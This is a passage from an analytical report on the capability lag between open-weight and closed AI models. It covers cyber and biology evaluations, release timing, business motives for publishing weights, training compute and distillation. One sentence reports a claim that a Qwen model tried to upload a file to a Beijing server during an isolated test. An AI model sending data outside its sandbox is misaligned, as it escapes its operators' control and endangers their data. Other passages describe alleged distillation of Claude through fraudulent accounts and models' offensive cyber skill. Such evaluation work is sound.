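| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Whole attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Attacks on single flaws | 4 to 5 months |
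| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attacks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from the kind of test used. Only Epoch AI's estimate does not fit this explanation, because it draws on an index in the style of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks on software flaws. That emphasis should have favoured GLM-5.3.

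The likely reason is that the closed frontier advanced unevenly. Six to seven months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights was roughly February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. (Counting back from Epoch AI's publication date gives March or April instead.) The next big advance was Mythos Preview. Suppose the closed frontier scored 100 in February and 130 in April. Open-weight models scoring 101 and 129 would both have caught up with February but not April, so they would have the same lag. GLM-5.3 could therefore have closed most of the gap to Mythos Preview without reducing its lag.

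The estimates are therefore compatible. Four to five months is a reasonable planning figure for attacks on single flaws, and seven to eight months for whole attacks. These estimates measure how much time defenders had before open-weight models reached capabilities they already have, so they do not show how long the next capability will take.

Models can recall code from memory, which could distort all the tests that use real software. Irregular reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws planted in open-source code, and code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so the scores of both may be too high. This would make the lag between them look too short only if open-weight models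 relied on memory more heavily, and Irregular's results don't show whether they do.

Public tests may considerably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI found something similar for programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote. AISI also used its own narrow tasks, which is a reason to trust its four-month result over a public leaderboard score.

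Some commentators think open-weight models already have hazardous capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In the same week, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate access to Mythos. That argument was premature, because the best open-weight model in June scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By the end of August the argument was nearly true of attacks on single flaws, but Irregular's results suggest that it was still wrong about long attacks.

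### Biology

The most detailed public comparison for biology dates from August 2025, when OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting (practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed model from April. DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

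These results suggest a lag of four months or less, but they are weak evidence. When several models score about the same, the test may be too easy to separate them. A good score on written questions also doesn't show that a model could help a novice do the work in a laboratory. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, even though the retrained versions stayed below its high-risk threshold.

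CAISI asked GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. It answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers but not how useful its answers would be to someone trying to cause harm. Confident, detailed answers that are wrong could even slow that person down.

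SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, came closer to measuring capability. According to The Next Web, it found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to compare with the cyber estimates.

General science scores also suggest that the gap in knowledge is small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 91% to 96% for the three leading closed models. On FrontierScience, which uses problems from international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed models 79% to 83%. Neither test is about weapons, but given these scores, a lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to be what keeps open-weight models behind.

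No published trial appears to measure how much a 2026 open-weight model helps novices with laboratory work, and no official test appears to check whether such a model answers hazardous biological questions correctly. There is also no series of results over time, which would be needed to properly estimate how far open-weight models lag in biology. Models' capabilities related to chemical and nuclear weapons have received even less public testing.

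The lack of results is less reassuring because closed models are not clearly below the level of concern. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. If open-weight models are as close behind in biology, some may already be capable enough that such help cannot be confidently ruled out, and the public tests could not show whether they are.

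### From servers to home computers

A second delay runs from the release of a model's weights to the day an ordinary computer can run an equally capable model. This delay matters because large open-weight models need data-centre hardware.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That year is measured from the closed frontier, so it already includes the lag of large open-weight models, and adding the two delays would double-count that lag. If a server-sized open-weight model matches the frontier after six months, the estimate implies one for a consumer card should follow at most six months later.

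That estimate is more than a year old and covers general performance, and there seems to be no equivalent for cyber or biology. The smaller models that developers now release alongside their largest ones are often still too big for a home computer. GLM-5.3 Flash, the light version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 160 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Some expensive desktop machines could hold the model, but a typical gaming computer could not.

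Money is a weak barrier in the meantime, because people can rent servers. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised rates that one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. A criminal group with a modest budget does not need to wait for a version that runs on a home computer. The second delay matters more for people who would not risk leaving a trail with a hosting company. It also matters more for how many people could use the model, since far more people own a graphics card than would ever set up a rented server.

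### When official tests appear

Government testers usually publish their results after a model's weights are public. The table shows the number of days between the release of each model's weights and the publication of each assessment.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Official assessment | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 |
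| DeepSeek R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | AISI, second half of July 2026 | About 83 to 94 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | AISI, second half of July 2026 | About 30 to 41 |
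| Kimi K3 | Planned for 27 July 2026 | AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 4 days before |

The long delays of 2025 partly reflect how CAISI published its work. It evaluated three DeepSeek models together, so the oldest had already been public for more than eight months (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In 2026 CAISI began to assess models one at a time. It published its evaluation of V4-Pro within a week and put the model about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026). By CAISI's (2026) dates, testing GLM-5.2 took 22 days and publishing the results took another nine.

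A month is a large part of a four-to-seven-month preparation time. But an assessment published after the open-weight model's release cannot lengthen that time, because the model already has whatever capability the testers find. Defenders can only learn from it that their time to prepare has ended.

Kimi K3 was different because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights 11 days later. The two institutes used that interval to test the model and publish a first result. Working faster meant a narrower assessment. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the scores of other models, and the testers called their findings preliminary. CAISI's slower report on GLM-5.2 covered nine capability benchmarks, the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking.

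Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights, announcing a delay of about two weeks for safety testing. Before release, it gave security partners it had chosen access to the model in controlled environments. The results from Anthropic, Epoch AI and Irregular came out in October, more than a month after the planned release date.

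## Why companies publish weights and when they hold them back

Companies publish weights to catch up with a stronger rival, to sell another product, or to reach customers who will not depend on someone else's servers. Most of these goals do not require a company to publish its best model. By November 2026, Meta and Alibaba were both keeping their strongest models closed and publishing the weights of weaker or smaller ones. Moonshot and Z.ai still published their strongest models, usually after selling access to them for up to two weeks.

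### Making a rival's product cheap

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough hardware can host the model and charge for access. Competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the servers, so anyone selling a similar closed model must charge less or offer something better. Publishing weights therefore suits a developer that is behind, because it has fewer sales to lose than its rivals.

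Moonshot charged a third as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about four cents per task on certain benchmarks, less than a twentieth of GPT-5.5's cost, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom* (2026). In October DeepSeek and its Shanghai competitor MiniMax cut their prices again, PYMNTS reported.

But a developer can undercut its rivals without publishing weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, which is closed. That is a quarter less than the overseas launch price of Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are public. Publishing weights does make a low price more credible, because other hosts could keep selling the model cheaply if its developer raised prices.

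Developers have less reason to publish weights as they catch up with their rivals. A company with the best model has no stronger rival to undercut, and if it published the weights, other companies hosting the model would take sales from its own service. Moonshot already limits that risk by requiring very large operators to sign a separate agreement.

A developer that lacks the chips to serve all its customers loses little by publishing its weights and letting other companies host the model. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, argues that restrictions on advanced chips pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that customers can run themselves. The shortage may not last for the largest companies. Alibaba is developing its own chips and wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by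 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

### Selling what a model needs

Nvidia can profit from a free model because anyone who runs it needs chips and may buy them from Nvidia. In October 2026 Nvidia and Reflection, another American developer, released open-weight models that companies can run on their own servers. The finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are already adapting Nvidia's models to financial documents, according to PYMNTS.

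Nvidia's interest in selling chips looks like the commercial motive most likely to survive as models become more capable, as long as better models keep needing more hardware. But developers of closed models buy Nvidia's chips too. Nvidia gains from a wider range of customers, which it could get without publishing a model as strong as the best closed ones.

Other companies collect the profit from most developers' open-weight models. Global Times reported that 16 chipmakers and developer communities, including Huawei Ascend and AMD, announced support for MiniMax's video model H3 on the day it was released. Xu Bing, who chairs a Chinese chip company, expects better open models to increase demand for AI agents, programming and video generation, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). That demand would help his company, but MiniMax would need another way to recover its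 training costs.

Alibaba can recover some of that cost through its cloud business. Its sales of AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in one quarter, and revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose by 53%, according to 24 Chasa's *„Алибаба“ обучава новия си ИИ модел Qwen с разработени от компанията чипове*. But the cloud business also gives Alibaba a reason to keep weights private, because other cloud companies can host an open Qwen model, while customers who want a closed one have to go to Alibaba. Publishing weights draws attention to a model, so it helps less once customers already want it.

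### Winning developers

Programmers who adopt an open-weight model write tools for it, adapt it to new uses and publish research on it, and the original developer can use what they discover in its next model. By March 2026 Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined. The national programme AI Singapore worked with Alibaba to build a model for Southeast Asian languages on the company's Qwen model, and the display maker BOE built one for its factories on Chinese open models, according to People's Daily. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) notes that researchers in China and the United States used to experiment mainly on Llama and now default to Qwen.

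Very few companies get these benefits, and one that publishes a good model may end up with neither revenue nor users. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Lambert expects competition to push many small and mid-sized developers into niches or different business plans.

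A popular open model can also help its developer's competitors. When Meta made Muse Spark a closed model in April 2026, it cited, among other concerns, other laboratories' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026). *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

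Companies will still benefit from attracting developers as models become more capable, but they can do this mostly by releasing small models while keeping their best ones closed. Many more programmers can run a model that fits on a single graphics card than one with 2.4 trillion parameters.

### Reaching customers who avoid foreign servers

Organisations that want to keep sensitive data in-house, or that fear losing access to another company's model, can run an open-weight model themselves. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (June 2026) advised companies to check whether their essential systems could fall back on an open-weight model they host, even a weaker one.

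Buyers may distrust a model's developer even if they can run the model locally. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025, cites several people whose organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Some companies fear that someone has tampered with the models' output. Nobody can rule this out without the training data, though Lambert thinks the models are probably safe. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian competitor, claimed that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Customers can block such transfers by running the model without internet access, but the allegation may still deter them.

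That distrust gives American and European developers a chance to compete even where Chinese models are cheaper or stronger. Reflection launched its model with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. In Europe, Mistral intends its trillion-parameter Large 4 to challenge Chinese dominance of open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie.

Companies need independence more as models become more capable, because a company that hands more work to a model loses more if its access ends. But a backup model only has to be good enough to keep the company running. The largest open-weight models are also too big for many of the customers who want independence. Understanding AI concluded that anyone using Kimi K2 Thinking, a download of more than 600 gigabytes, would in practice need Moonshot's service, another host or their own cluster of servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more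 than twice that size.

### Open models' share of revenue

Open models account for 20% of the tokens that AI models process but only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures that Open Source Initiative cites. That leaves closed models with 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue:

- Closed models: 96 ÷ 80 = 1.2
- Open models: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

A token processed by a closed model therefore brings in about six times as much revenue as one processed by an open model. A large difference is unsurprising, since low prices are part of the appeal of open models. But the 4% probably overstates what developers earn, because hosting companies that paid nothing towards training can take a share of it. An organisation that runs a free model on its own servers may pay the developer nothing.

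Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, may overstate the commercial strength of Chinese developers. People's Daily reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there between 9 and 15 November, their 29th consecutive week in first place. That is about 17 trillion tokens a day, while the newspaper puts total use in China at more than 500 trillion a day. Programmers on OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, so their choices are a poor guide to what large companies will pay for. The count also groups models by nationality, so it may include closed Chinese models.

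People's Daily argues that developers can still build sustainable businesses from hosting, agent platforms and fine-tuning, but it gives no profit figures. Investors can cover losses for a while. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media.

DeepSeek also has a noncommercial motive. Understanding AI reports that it belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer and explicitly aims to develop artificial general intelligence through open models. It could in principle keep publishing at a loss for as long as its owner approved, but outside investors may be less patient.

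### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights private. In its press release, the company promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but gave no names, sizes, licence or date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

The decision was less of a break with the past than it seemed. In February Alibaba published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, then kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line with public weights.

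Alibaba's reasons are unclear. VentureBeat linked the earlier decision to close Qwen3.7-Max to the departure of several leaders of the Qwen team. The departures cannot fully explain the policy, because Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max afterward.

Safety is another possible reason for withholding weights. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills and kept data for defensive work. It also added training to reduce the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But these precautions would be at least as useful in an open release, because users can remove a model's refusals but would find it harder to teach the model skills it never learned.

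Qwen4-Max was not far ahead of the models people could already download. Alibaba's own charts put it first on only four of 16 benchmarks. It scored 75.7 on the programming test DeepSWE, compared with 75.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Even if Alibaba withheld the weights because it worried about what the public could do with them, Moonshot had already published a model that was about as good at programming.

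A commercial explanation fits better, although it is a guess. Qwen3.8-Max was a larger version of a design that Alibaba had already published in February. Alibaba redesigned several parts of the architecture for Qwen4-Max, and the average cost per task on its internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Publishing Qwen4-Max's weights would reveal much of the new design and let other hosts benefit from the savings.

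Alibaba can keep its own model closed and still gain from open models that other companies publish. It is an investor in Moonshot, and its cloud business can host those models.

### Meta opens a weaker model

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

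Meta released a larger open-weight model after it had a stronger closed model to sell. On 12 October it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, Anews reported. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date". Neither Anews nor TechCentral.ie identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the model Meta promised in August, so it is unclear whether Meta kept that promise or substituted another model.

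Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta has published no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders cannot measure how much it is holding back, and its reasons are hard to assess.

The policy also seems inconsistent with what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said about openness. In an essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, he criticised the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" can make it safe, Business Standard reported. He later suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta now keeps Wonder secret.

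Offering both open and closed models makes commercial sense for Meta, which can charge for the closed ones through its own service while the open ones attract developers. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's change of course to the rising cost of running AI and to companies' demand for control over their models. Muse Spark Open addresses both and sets Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can run on two linked Mac Studios with Apple's M5 Ultra chips.

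### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a company holding back weights for safety. When it announced the model on 14 August, Z.ai said it needed the time for safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). SemiAnalysis quotes the same two-week schedule from Z.ai's launch post. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face does not mention the delay but acknowledges that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

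The scores on that page show why Z.ai might have hesitated. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve attacking software flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The strongest closed model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 216.

Z.ai gave some users access to the model during the delay, but reports differ on who they were. SemiAnalysis reported that customers could use it through Z.ai's paid API and its coding subscription, while Axios reported that only selected security partners had access. The reports could both be right if the partners got the security functions and paying customers got a more restricted version, but neither source confirms this.

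The delay was also not much longer than the delays at other companies that gave no safety reason. The table shows when each model became available as a hosted service and when its weights were released.

| Model | Hosted service | Weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | By 14 June 2026 | 16 June | At least 2 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | Promised for the following week | 7 to 13 days |
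| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for 28 August | 14 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | No plan announced | None |

Developers have a commercial reason to delay publishing a model's weights, because until then they can sell access to it without competition from other hosts. For GLM-5.3, the safety tests made this period perhaps a few days longer than it was for Kimi K3.

Z.ai also used the launch to advertise its security work. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it considered high-risk or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. The delay did Z.ai little harm, though its safety reason may still have been sincere.

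The weights are now public, and the model had about 410,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. Z.ai acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks.

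### Closed flagship first, open model later

Meta and Alibaba now keep a flagship model closed and publish the weights of other models alongside it. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to a model first, then publish its weights within about two weeks. Users wait for weights in both cases, but they may never get those of Meta's and Alibaba's best models.

The split does not fit the idea that companies with other products to sell have the most reason to be open. Meta and Alibaba have far more ways than Moonshot to profit from a free model, but they already have the customers and attention that a start-up can gain by publishing. If Moonshot and Z.ai come to depend on large paying customers, they will have more reason to keep their best models closed. State pressure could push them toward either publishing or withholding their models.

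If more companies kept their flagship models closed, the three measures of pace would be affected differently. The total number of releases might well rise, because companies could publish several small models for each flagship they withheld, but the number of releases near the open frontier would fall.

The open frontier would be affected only if most of the leading developers withheld their weights. If one does, the frontier drops only to the next-best published model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is public, so Alibaba's decision to withhold has probably made little difference so far. But only three companies published models at that level in the first five months of 2026.

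Suppose that both frontiers rise by 15 points a year, open models trail by six months, and every leading open developer adds a further delay:

| Added delay | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| 2 weeks | About 6.5 months | 8.1 points |
| 6 months | 12 months | 15 points |

Delays like Z.ai's would barely show in the data, while a six-month delay would double both the lag and the gap. If companies gradually lengthened the delay from nothing to six months over two years, the open frontier's growth would fall from 15 to 11.25 points a year (15 × 0.75), then return to 15 once the longer delay had become normal. Anyone watching only published models could mistake the slowdown for slower technical progress, even though developers would be improving their private models as fast as before.

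## Whether open developers can keep up with closed ones

Open developers have stayed roughly half a year behind closed ones with about a tenth of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP). They can do this because methods improve, so matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. Distillation further reduces the compute needed, though researchers disagree about how much. The lag would probably grow if closed developers' advantage in compute rose well above tenfold, or if they stopped selling access to their best models.

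### Training compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio is similar for some individual models. These estimates come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table:

| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
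| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | Open weights | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open weights | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open weights | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
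| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open weights | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and about 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower, so a larger training run does not guarantee a better model.

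These figures leave out most of developers' compute spending, which goes to experiments before the final training run. A company that could afford to train Kimi K2.5 once might not be able to afford the research that led to it.

The table lists no training compute for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, and it predates Kimi K3. The number of weights is a poor substitute for training compute, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. The ratio for the largest models of mid-2026 could therefore be quite different from 11.

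### How fast training becomes cheaper

Suppose that Kimi K2.5 had exactly matched GPT-5. Moonshot would have reached the same capability with 11.4 times less compute after 173 days, or 0.474 years. Compounded over a full year, this would be:

11.4^(1 ÷ 0.474) ≈ 170

A 170-fold yearly gain is hard to believe, because a training run that needed a whole data centre one year would need less than 1% of it the next.

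The calculation extrapolates from less than half a year to a full year, which more than squares any error in the compute figures. The yearly gain would be 17-fold if GPT-5 used a third of the estimated compute, and about 1,700-fold if it used three times the estimate. The two models' ECI error ranges also overlap almost entirely. Finally, the calculation treats the whole difference in compute as progress made in those months, but Moonshot may already have been using compute more efficiently than OpenAI when GPT-5 came out.

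Comparisons are safer between models that used similar amounts of compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.3 points higher than the updated R1, which came out six months earlier and used about 5% less compute. That is a gain of 8.3 points a year from better methods and data.

Two OpenAI models released two days apart, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, provide a rough conversion from points to compute. GPT-5 used 13 times as much compute and scored 9.2 points higher, so ten times the compute was worth about 8 points. At that rate, DeepSeek's progress was equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency a year. The same threefold error in GPT-5's compute would now move that estimate only to between fourfold and 28-fold, although errors in the scores widen the range. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-4, which is almost three years older, gives about 15-fold a year by the same conversion.

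Open developers train their models later than closed ones, when reaching the same capability costs less. A gain in training efficiency of around tenfold a year could explain most of how they keep up.

### Copying methods

Developers with little compute have a strong reason to use it well, and some of them have invented important methods. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts) that takes less compute. But Epoch AI doubts that such developers can invent more than richer ones, which can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from Google, and reasoning models came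 from OpenAI.

Copying is more promising. Knowing that something is possible helps, even without knowing how to do it. In 2021, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

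Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one closed developer makes an advance and others work out how to reproduce it. On the paper's benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. That trend is based on only three eras and depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of each. For example, open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 in the same tests. Closed developers also keep releasing better models while open developers catch up with an older one, so a shorter catch-up time does not necessarily mean that open models are less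 far behind the best closed ones.

Copying cannot eliminate the lag, because even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their weights and research. Chinese developers get an added benefit from openness because they build on one another's work. Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, thinks this intentional sharing spreads breakthroughs faster than informal gossip does in Silicon Valley.

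### What distillation transfers

In its original form, distillation trains a small model to match the probability that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Closed developers' services don't reveal those probabilities, so rivals have to learn from finished answers instead. The process usually has three steps:

1. Collect many prompts that require a particular skill, such as programming, and have the stronger model answer them, preferably with its reasoning.
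2. Train the weaker model to reproduce those answers.
3. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the weaker model attempts new tasks and learns from its own successes.

The stronger model's answers matter mainly in the second step. Reinforcement learning cannot begin until a model sometimes succeeds, and training on copied answers is a cheap way to reach that point. After that, the model needs to train on its own attempts.

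DeepSeek used distillation to train several Qwen models on about 800,000 answers from its R1 model, or around 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 73% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%. Distillation therefore works less well for smaller models.

It is harder to measure how much distillation reduces the compute needed for general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold, but less than tenfold. It also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse on other tasks.

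### Anthropic's allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, which it does not sell in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be useful training data. Outsiders cannot check these attributions without Anthropic's records.

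*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and that DeepSeek had not commented on them publicly. None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's claims when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The later allegations were much larger. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic counted more than 23 million for Moonshot over those months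 and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic指中国AI公司疑将军警内部信息发给美国AI*. Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models.

Most of the replies disputed how much distillation matters and did not address the accounts. Alibaba did not respond to Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026)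 reported the ministry's response that the claims had no basis in evidence or law and that American developers also distil Chinese models. Asked about Anthropic's report, a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was unfamiliar with the details, according to HK01's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*.

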